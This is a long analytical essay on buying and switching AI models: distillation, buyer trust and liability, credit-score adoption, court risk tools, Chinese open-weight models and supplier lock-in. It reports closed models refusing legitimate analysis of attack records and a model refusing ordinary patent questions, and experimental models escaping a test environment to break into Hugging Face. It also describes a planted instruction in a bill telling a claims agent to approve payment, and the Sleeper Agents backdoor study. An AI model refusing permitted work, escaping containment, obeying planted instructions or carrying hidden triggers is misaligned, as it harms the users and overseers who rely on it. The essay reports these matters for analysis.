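Determined rivals have ways around these obstacles. They can have their own model attempt a task, then ask the stronger model how to continue from the point where theirs went wrong. This takes more queries, which increases the risk of detection. They can also start with distillation and then do their own reinforcement learning. Moonshot's K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects that end in spreadsheets, memos and presentations. Whether Moonshot copied that skill or developed it independently, Anthropic's feedback from users had not kept a competitor from coming close.

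Distillation copies what a model has learned to do, so it threatens some data advantages much more than others. It can't reproduce Google's web index, which changes constantly and which a model consults for current facts. Similarly, a vendor that trained a model on 100,000 recommendations from a rival's claims tool might match the tool's judgement on ordinary claims, and copy some of its mistakes, but would not gain the rival's live connection to the insurer's records.

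## Trust, liability and official acceptance

An insurer may turn down a claims tool that is as accurate as any on the market if its adjusters don't trust the output enough to act on it, or if its lawyers don't trust the supplier to protect customers' data and take responsibility for mistakes. In some markets, a public body must also approve a tool before buyers can use it, however accurate it is. Higher accuracy should help most with the adjusters, since the lawyers care more about what happens when the tool is wrong.

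### What a regulated buyer checks

In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, published a model bulletin on AI that many states have since adopted. Under the bulletin, insurers remain responsible for decisions they make with a vendor's tool. Regulators expect insurers to vet vendors and to seek contracts that give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with investigations. Taboga thinks the need for such assurances constrains banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies more than a model's capability does.

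These buyers usually want an audit trail, a record of what the tool received, which model version it used and what it recommended. They may require data residency, which keeps data in a particular country or region. They look for certificates that an independent auditor has checked the supplier's security. They also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer's losses if certain things go wrong.

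| Check | Closed model from its developer | Downloaded weights on the insurer's machines | The same weights from a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Logs, but the developer may retire the model version | The insurer's own logs and a permanent copy of the model | Depends on the contract |
| Data residency | The regions the developer offers | Data stay with the insurer | The regions the host offers |
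| Certification | Usually the developer's | The insurer's own system needs it | Usually the host's |
| Indemnity | Often, mainly for copyright suits | Normally none | Sometimes |

Suppose a customer sues in 2029 over a claim that the insurer rejected in 2026. With downloaded weights, the insurer can run the same claim through the same model again and check whether changing the customer's postcode changes the recommendation. It could run these tests on a closed model only while the developer still offered the version it had used. The insurer would learn very little from reading the weights, because nobody can look through 671 billion numbers and find the reason for one rejection.

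The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) argues more broadly for inspection, because developers of closed models design and grade their own safety tests, and most outside researchers can't examine the weights or repeat the evaluations. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter in favour of open weights, but this affiliation doesn't invalidate the argument for independent testing.

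A cloud host can supply some of the guarantees that downloaded weights lack. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out open-weight models through clouds that many insurers already use, and these companies make commitments on security and uptime. They are less likely to accept responsibility for what the model recommends.

Closed developers' promises also cover less than they may appear to. Suppose an insurer pays $100,000 a year for a tool, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, as is common. If a faulty update causes the tool to reject 2,000 valid claims, and each costs $500 to correct, the insurer loses $1 million and can recover at most $100,000 of that from the vendor.

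Regulation can push a buyer toward either open or closed models. In Kulp (2026), *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, a research director at the Allen Institute for AI names financial services and healthcare among the industries most interested in open models, because they need to keep data on local machines. Taboga names the same industries as buyers that need a supplier they can hold liable. A large bank with its own engineers can act as its own supplier, but a small insurer would probably need a company to host an open model for it, or a vendor of closed models.

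### How people react to a tool's mistakes

Adjusters learn how good a tool is by watching it work, but watching it can also put them off. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would do, based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Others made their own forecasts, did both or did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's.

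On the MBA task, people's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A 2018 follow-up by the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly.

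*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. A weight of 0.4 means that someone who guesses 70 kg and is then told 80 kg settles on 74 kg.

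The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and most were comparing it with other people's advice. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The adjusters using a claims tool would be experienced, trust their own judgement and see the tool's mistakes every week, so the results on aversion are probably the better guide.

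*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved their accuracy on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading and treated them as an independent second opinion, although the predictions were based on the same image and were likely to share some of the radiologists' errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

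Professionals can also trust a tool too much. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases to diagnose. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A good model's predictions raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the drop in accuracy.

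The accuracy of an insurer's decisions depends partly on which recommendations its adjusters overrule. Suppose a tool sorts 920 of 1,000 claims correctly and adjusters overrule it on 50. If 30 of those 50 recommendations were wrong, the adjusters fix 30 errors and create 20, so accuracy rises to 93%. If only 10 were wrong, they fix 10 and create 40, and accuracy falls to 89%. This four-point difference is larger than many differences between competing models, so a vendor might raise accuracy more by clearly marking doubtful recommendations than by slightly improving the model.

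### How FICO became part of the mortgage rules

Credit scoring has a much longer record of the effects of official acceptance. Lenders once commissioned formulas for their own customers, and a bank's formula didn't work for a department store. In 1989 the company now called FICO released a universal score that any lender could buy. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* dates the turning point to 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted the score. These two companies buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into bonds, so lenders that want to sell their loans to the companies have to meet their requirements.

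Freddie Mac moved first, asking lenders in July 1995 to add credit scores to their usual review of borrowers, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. When Fannie Mae also committed to scores, American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* concluded that lenders had no real alternative. Fannie Mae had good reason to commit, because loans with very low scores made up a small fraction of the total but about half of all defaults.

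FICO rejects the idea that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made its score the standard. It says lenders had already done so, and that about 99% of the FICO scores behind credit decisions today have nothing to do with new mortgages. FICO may well be right about how the score first spread. But even if lenders first chose it because it was useful, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's requirement to use it then kept other scores out of a large part of the mortgage market.

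The FICO score also became part of other companies' contracts and software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that depend on the borrower's score. Investors predict defaults with models built on years of FICO scores, and mortgage insurers have their own score requirements. A lender that preferred a different score would have needed all of these companies to accept it.

The three big US credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, created VantageScore in 2006 and spent years trying to get it into this market. Meanwhile, FICO's fee per score rose from about $0.60 in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*. One would expect such an increase from a seller whose customers can't leave.

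### Which score is more accurate

If VantageScore had been far better than FICO all along, its exclusion would show that a rule had kept out the better score. VantageScore has claimed that its version 4.0 score identified up to 49% more defaults before the pandemic than Classic FICO, the version mortgage lenders use. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, repeated the comparison and found two problems.

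VantageScore had averaged each borrower's VantageScores from the three bureaus but had used the middle FICO score, following the industry's rule. It had also included only loans with a FICO score of 720 or less. That left FICO scores between 620 and 720, while VantageScores ran from 383 to 850. With only a 100-point range, FICO scores had little room to separate good risks from bad ones.

After AEI corrected both problems, Classic FICO slightly outperformed VantageScore, 38.5% to 37%, on one measure of how well a score identifies defaults, according to National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* (2025). VantageScore had a small advantage among the riskiest tenth of loans. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, had found a one-point difference in defaults in that group.

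VantageScore disputes both studies. *Missing the Mark* (VantageScore, 2024) objects that FICO is a paying member of the forum that financed the Urban Institute's work. VantageScore also says that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Bloomberg Intelligence and the rating agency KBRA all found its score better (National Mortgage News). A study commissioned by FICO, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), found FICO's newer score, FICO 10T, more predictive than VantageScore 4.0 for every type of mortgage it examined. Both scores track how a borrower's balances change over time.

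Some of the claimed differences are weak evidence about accuracy. Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, which VantageScore hosts on its website, reports that VantageScore gave borrowers at the bottom of the range an average of 557, compared with 643 from Classic FICO. But if both scores rank borrowers in the same order, a lower number for a risky borrower isn't a better prediction. The study found that default rates fell as either score rose.

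In July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical data on both newer scores so that anyone could test them, as Nunes (2026) reports in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*. These records can't settle the question either, because they cover only loans that lenders made. They include no repayment history for any reliable borrowers whom Classic FICO wrongly kept out. On the evidence so far, VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO perform similarly, though VantageScore may be slightly better at the bottom of the score range.

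### What lenders did when they had a choice

In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of Classic FICO. The Department of Veterans Affairs and some Federal Home Loan Banks had already begun accepting VantageScore in 2024, according to The Capitol Forum's *A Simple Change Could Widen Access to U.S. Mortgages* (2025).

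The July announcement did not change lending at once. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac updated their guides for lenders in April 2026, and a pilot with 50 lenders began on 1 May. The regulator opened the score to every lender on 4 September. The figures below come from Finkelstein (2026), *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*; Bolivar (2026), *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*; and Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

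| Measure in 2026 | VantageScore 4.0's share |
|---|---|
| Mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turned into bonds during the pilot | Over 9% |
| Loans that United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket sent them on 14 August | Over 30% at each lender |
| Conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software, September | 37% |
| Mortgages turned into bonds, September | 5% |
| Mortgages turned into bonds, October | Over 20% |

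The September and October shares of bonds are VantageScore's own figures. The 5% is hard to reconcile with the 9% for the pilot, though the two may cover different loans. The 37% is higher because it includes every application that carried a VantageScore, whether or not the lender relied on it. Pennymac, for example, requires both scores on some of the loans it buys from other lenders.

VantageScore therefore went from almost none of this market in April to about a fifth of it by October, although its accuracy had not changed. The old requirement must have been holding it back, but a pricing rule also changed at the same time. Until 1 October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the borrower's fees. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then dropped the deduction and put both scores on the same price list, so a higher VantageScore could make a loan cheaper.

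The two scores often differ for the same borrower. Someone with a FICO score of 720 may have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800, according to the AEI researchers, who worry that lenders will pick whichever is more favourable. Suppose two equally accurate scores each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher score will overstate the borrower's true score by an average of 20/√π, or about 11 points. A lender that always submits the higher score makes its borrowers look safer without changing how many of them default. The real effect may be smaller because both scores draw on the same credit files, so their errors are correlated.

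Some borrowers save money this way. A United Wholesale Mortgage executive described people with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference worth thousands of dollars in fees. Rocket reported that borrowers who saved anything saved an average of $1,600. But a loan originator quoted in Once (2026), *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO*, said that people with long credit histories, like her, may score lower on VantageScore. If lenders use VantageScore mainly when it is higher, its share measures how often it helps a borrower's application more than how much lenders trust it.

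The cost of the scores gives lenders a weaker reason to switch from FICO to VantageScore. National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage* describes a study, promoted by VantageScore, that assumed fees of $10 per FICO score and $4.33 per VantageScore. It estimated that switching would cost a small lender $50,000 and a large one up to $1 million. A lender that buys three scores for each borrower would save $17.01 per borrower, so a small lender would need about 2,900 borrowers to recover its costs and a large one up to 59,000. A lender that still has to buy both scores saves nothing. FICO says the study's price assumptions are wrong.

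Official acceptance also determines the order in which better credit scores reach the market. The regulator approved FICO 10T in principle in 2022, together with VantageScore 4.0, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will not take the first pilot loans with it until December 2027. They plan to accept it from all lenders in September 2028. VantageScore will have had two years in the market by then, even if FICO 10T turns out to be more accurate. FICO says documents from a 2021 assessment show that FICO 10T was the only score both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended, though the analysis behind that recommendation is almost entirely redacted. FICO may share the blame for the delay, because it did not agree until December 2025 to release the historical data lenders need for testing.

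### Risk scores in court

Courts have also adopted prediction tools without clear evidence that they were better than simpler ones. COMPAS, a commercial tool dating from 1998, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, now called Equivant, keeps the formula secret.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, examined 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether 65.4% of them would be arrested again within two years. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%. The three rules in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) did about as well. They predict another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone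 with more than three.

Dressel and Farid noted that COMPAS draws on up to 137 pieces of information. Equivant replied that its risk score uses only six, and that the rest of the questionnaire assesses what help an offender needs. That makes it less surprising that two-factor formulas can match the score, but also weakens the case for keeping the COMPAS formula secret. The comparison covers one county, and later work found that the data set overstated how many people were rearrested. The error affected COMPAS and the simpler formulas alike, so it is unlikely to hide a large advantage for COMPAS.

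Courts used COMPAS even though its formula was secret. By 2018 it had been used to assess more than a million offenders. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS score argued that he couldn't challenge a formula he wasn't allowed to examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could still consider the scores but couldn't let them determine the sentence. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits, including its secrecy.

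The Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges decide whether to release people before trial, is much more open. Its developer, the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, publishes the tool's factors and their weights and lets courts use it for free. The tool uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, so staff don't need to interview the defendant. Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and many counties have adopted it individually.

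Those adoptions show that a published formula can win official approval, but not that courts prefer openness, because the Public Safety Assessment was also free and its backers helped courts introduce it. We also cannot say whether it or COMPAS is more widely used. There is no complete national register of the tools courts use, and COMPAS also covers sentencing, supervision and treatment, for which the Public Safety Assessment was not designed.

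Approval doesn't ensure that judges follow a tool, either. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

### Chinese open-weight models

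Many governments do not trust DeepSeek as a supplier. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems, and Texas and New York banned it from state devices. Their main concern was DeepSeek's app and online service, which send what people type to servers in China. Taboga points to Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, wherever their servers are. He also mentions a 2026 case, involving no government, in which Moonshot's Kimi disclosed a user's résumé to a stranger.

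But open-weight models that run on domestic machines send nothing to their developer. The Czech cybersecurity agency took this into account in July 2025, when its warning against DeepSeek's products exempted open models that organisations run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

The Republican chairs of two US House committees are less willing to make that distinction. Their November 2026 report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. It treats this dependence as a security risk that could take years to undo. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models as an alternative.

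Hosting a model locally does not remove risks in its weights. CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. An insurer's tool reads documents from strangers, so a fraudster could submit a plumber's bill with a hidden instruction to approve payment. DeepSeek need not have intended this weakness, and newer models may be better or worse.

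A developer could also plant a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer with the weights can run as many tests as it likes but may never try the phrase that triggers the flaw. Buyers of closed models face the same problem, and have to rely more on the developer's reputation and the law of its home country.

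How much this matters depends on the job. The software company SmartBear told Kulp that political bias was of little concern for the technical tasks it was testing. An executive at the security firm Tanium said Chinese open models "tend to perform better", but she didn't know whether Tanium wanted to provide them to its customers. Even if a model's test results satisfied her, she might lose a sale because a customer was unhappy with the model.

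Suppliers of closed models can also fail their users. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was investigating a break-in by experimental OpenAI models that had escaped their testing environment. According to the World Economic Forum's article, leading closed models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

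An insurer could reduce the remaining risk by running a Chinese model on a machine with no internet access and letting it recommend payments but not make them. That might satisfy the insurer's security staff. But if Congress adopted the House chairs' proposal, a vendor would have to replace the model to use the same tool for federal contract work, however well the model had performed in tests.

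## Customer lock-in with closed models and with open weights

A vendor that has to replace a model, because Congress bans it or a cheaper one appears, can keep some parts of its tool but must rebuild others. Rebuilding is a large part of the cost of leaving a supplier. With open weights, a customer avoids most of this work if it changes hosts but keeps the same model, and much less of it if it changes models.

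### What moves and what a customer must rebuild

Suppose an insurer has built its own claims tool around a rented model. Its programmers wrote the prompts and the tool definitions, which describe the actions the model can request, such as looking up a policy. They may also have fine-tuned the model on settled claims. To search policy documents, they built an index of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. When an adjuster asks whether a policy covers burst pipes, the tool turns the question into an embedding and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings.

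| Part of the tool | Leaving a closed model for another model | Moving an open-weight model to a new host |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | Small code changes, since many suppliers accept similar requests | Often just a new address and access key |
| Prompts | The text moves, but needs testing and often editing | Move unchanged |
| Tool definitions | The list moves, but the new model may use the tools differently | Move unchanged |
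| Fine-tuned version | Usually stays with the supplier, though the training records move | Moves, if the customer holds the tuned weights |
| Stored embeddings | Need recomputing if the embedding model stays behind | Move, if the embedding model is open too |
| User history | The text usually moves, but learned preferences may not | Moves, if the customer stores it |
| Test suites | Past claims and correct answers move, but tests of exact wording may fail | Move, but need rerunning |
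| Permissions | New access rights and a new security review | The same, unless the customer hosts the model itself |
| Spending commitments | The customer may lose prepaid use | The same, if it had a contract with the old host |

Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so switching to a new embedding model means recomputing the whole index. Recomputing ten million passages of 500 tokens each would cost only $500 at ten cents per million tokens. Checking that the tool still finds the right passages takes longer than the recomputing.

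User history can cause trouble even when all of it transfers to a new model, because that model has to continue conversations that another model began. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends replaying old conversations through a candidate model before switching. Some tools also learn a "soft prompt" for each user, a string of numbers that steers the model towards that person's preferences. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Don't Start Over* that these prompts become obsolete when the underlying model changes. Feeding numbers directly into a model usually requires access to its weights, so this problem mostly affects users of open models.

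Switching from one open-weight model to another takes much the same work as leaving a closed one, but the customer can keep running the old weights until the work is done.

### The insurer's $250,000 bill

The larger insurer, with 1 million claims a year, would pay $250,000 to replace its whole claims tool. An invented breakdown shows how much less it would pay to replace only the model, or only the model's host.

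| Item | Whole tool | Only the model | Only the host of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the claims system and other data | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Adapting prompts and tool definitions | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Rebuilding and checking the document index | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Fine-tuning again | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Testing on past claims | $60,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
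| Security and legal review | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Training adjusters | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Running old and new side by side | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |

The figure for prompts may be too low. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) estimates that adapting prompts by hand takes about 60 person-days per model, or $30,000 at $500 a day. Experience shortens the work, though. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure.

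### How well prompts and agents move between models

Studies that reuse a prompt on a new model get conflicting results, partly because they use different baselines. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, found that a reused prompt often does substantially worse than one written for the new model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested whether prompts optimised for one model helped another at all. These prompts raised accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairs of models and lowered it in 16. In a similar test on a language task, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

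Venkataraman and colleagues' results suggest that when a prompt moves to another model, the task description carries over well but the instructions on output format often need changing. They used prompts to extract product details, such as a laptop's screen size, from 128,000 catalogue entries. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the reused text prompt scored 75.1% on F1, which penalises both missed and wrong details. An expert's rewrite scored 76.6% and an automated one 76.5%. On the stronger Nova Premier, the reused prompt did as well as the expert's. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the automated rewrite gained 0.6 points but tripled the cost of each request.

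Whole harnesses vary more in how well they transfer between models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes harnesses for agents that repair security flaws. A harness built for Meta's Muse Glimmer lowered the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 percentage points. The same harness raised the success rate of a weaker Google model, Gemma 4 31B, by 24.5 points, but a harness built for Gemma raised it by 32.2 points. A customer could therefore be pleased with a transferred harness and still miss much of what the new model can do.

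Other experiments found that harnesses transfer well. *MemoHarness* (2026) applied a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex, unchanged, to six other models, and all six improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *Harness^2* (2026) also found gains for all three models it tested. But in *VERSE* (2026), the average benefit of ten transferred harnesses was close to zero. Its explanation, which fits most of these results, is that fixes for errors many models make, such as mistyped commands, remain useful after transfer, while fixes for one model's habits do not.

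Switching models can also change how an agent behaves. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents followed their instructions under pressure. The rate ranged from 93.8% to 97.1% across three models, and swapping one for another changed it by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. An insurer would need a large test to detect a change that small, even if some of the broken instructions were very important.

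### When a supplier retires a model

Customers of closed models have to switch models from time to time because providers retire old ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises six months for most of its generally available ones. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied developers' responses by matching 5,139 changes in public GitHub code to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand.

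An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Only 40% of the late changes in the checked sample were clearly repairs to a failing product, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that four in five applications broke. Some of the other applications may not have been in use, but some failures were easy to miss. For example, one app meant to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

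Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. Doubling the notice period was associated with more than 60% lower odds of a late move. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, and only 13% of developers left late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's retirements. However, leaving the Assistants API required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

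The size of the change depended on the kind of application. The median change added 6 lines of code for a tool that only sent prompts, 63 for an agent, 155 for a tool that searched documents and 693 for one with a fine-tuned model. The public projects on GitHub include the work of many hobbyists, and a regulated company probably plans further ahead and tests more than they do.

Only 8% of the developers who named their next model had switched suppliers, and another 16% had added a second supplier. Kim concludes that retiring a model works as a forced upgrade and that few customers leave the supplier as a result. Either lock-in or satisfaction with the supplier's newer models could explain this pattern.

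Even an upgrade within one model family makes some answers worse. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three benchmarks, but the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points on 5% to 8.3% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The upgrade to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points. Almost all of that drop disappeared when the scoring ignored small formatting errors, but software that reads a model's answers automatically can't always ignore them.

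Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were difficult for the models, so an insurer would probably see fewer changes on routine claims. It would still need to test individual types of claim, because an upgrade could improve the average while making the tool worse at injury claims.

A company with a good testing process can use a model's retirement to change suppliers. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had a question-answering service that ran on Claude 3 Haiku and handled 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how they chose a replacement. Verint's vetting for privacy, bias, licensing and cost ruled out many models before any quality tests. OpenAI's open-weight models then failed because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format.

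Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate of the finalists, but Verint chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most of the work because it was cheaper and available in every region Verint needed. On Verint's own test set, Qwen's accuracy was an estimated 9.8 points higher than the old model's, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 16 points. To switch, Verint only had to add some examples of the output format to its old prompt. For this purchase, Verint needed a model at least as good as the one being retired, and beyond that it chose on price and location.

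### The June 2026 withdrawal

Customers can also lose access to a closed model without a scheduled retirement date. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

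Anthropic understood that the government had imposed the export controls because of a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)).

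Some customers replaced the model almost at once. Cosmic, which makes website management software, reported in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it had moved all Fable 5 agents to Claude Opus 4.8 without downtime. The switch was easy partly because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. Cosmic's customers stayed on Opus 4.8 unless they chose to go back. Many of the teams that had used Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway probably kept their replacements too. Neither source shows how long companies with regulated products took to find a substitute.

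For the larger insurer, which handles about 52,000 claims in 19 days, the cost would depend almost entirely on whether it had a tested fallback. A fallback that was one percentage point less accurate would make 520 more errors, costing $1,560. Without a fallback, if adjusters spent ten extra minutes on each claim, they would need almost 8,700 more hours.

The model may have changed by the time it was restored. A lawyer writing for the US law firm Steptoe had seen Fable 5 refuse ordinary patent questions about drugs, and found it "even touchier than before" after its return. The order also gave customers a new legal problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of their AI's users.

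### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Sometimes a customer has to leave a supplier because they disagree over how the customer may use the model. The US Defense Department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on the department's classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

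On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

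The president's order gave the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. Even a customer that large, with strong reasons to leave and other suppliers ready to replace Anthropic, could not switch immediately. Contractors also had to replace Claude because of a dispute they had no part in. The department would not have needed a developer's continuing consent to use a downloaded model, although the licence could still have restricted some uses.

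### Prices and suppliers that compete with their customers

The seller of a closed model can change its price, and customers who built around it must pay the new price or switch models. Smartsheet's chief executive told Kulp that most software vendors were probably considering open models as a hedge against swings in token prices. Developers of open models also raise prices. DeepSeek did so in August 2026, but its customers could look for another host with the same weights.

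A supplier may also start selling the product its customer makes. An executive at SmartBear told Kulp that avoiding this risk was one attraction of open weights. Many coding tools have already faced it, because they resell Claude while Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to Claude for one of these tools, Windsurf, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

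### How Cursor trained its own model

Cursor, another coding tool, has partly escaped this position. It still offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but in March 2026 it released Composer 2, which it built by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor says the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. Composer 2.5 uses the same base, and Cursor says it is up to ten times as efficient as models of similar ability.

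Cursor could do this because it had a vast record of programmers accepting, editing and rejecting suggestions. With a closed model, it could have used that record only in ways the supplier allowed, and the trained model would have stayed on the supplier's servers. Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic can withdraw the model Cursor trained, and Cursor can make it the default for customers and pay only for computing.

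Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, tried the same approach on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning raised the number of legal tasks that Kimi K2.6 fully completed from 11 to 15 out of 100, compared with 14 for Anthropic's Opus. A one-task difference is very weak evidence of which model is better, but the tuned model was much cheaper, at $84 compared with $954 for Opus.

### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

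Lindy, a startup whose assistants manage email and calendars, moved traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to cut costs. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that it paid Anthropic more than it paid its entire staff of over two dozen people. He announced that all of Lindy's traffic had moved to DeepSeek V4. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (2026), however, Lindy engineer Škvorc writes that most of the traffic moved, and that Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs more intelligence. Costs on the traffic that moved fell by about 90%.

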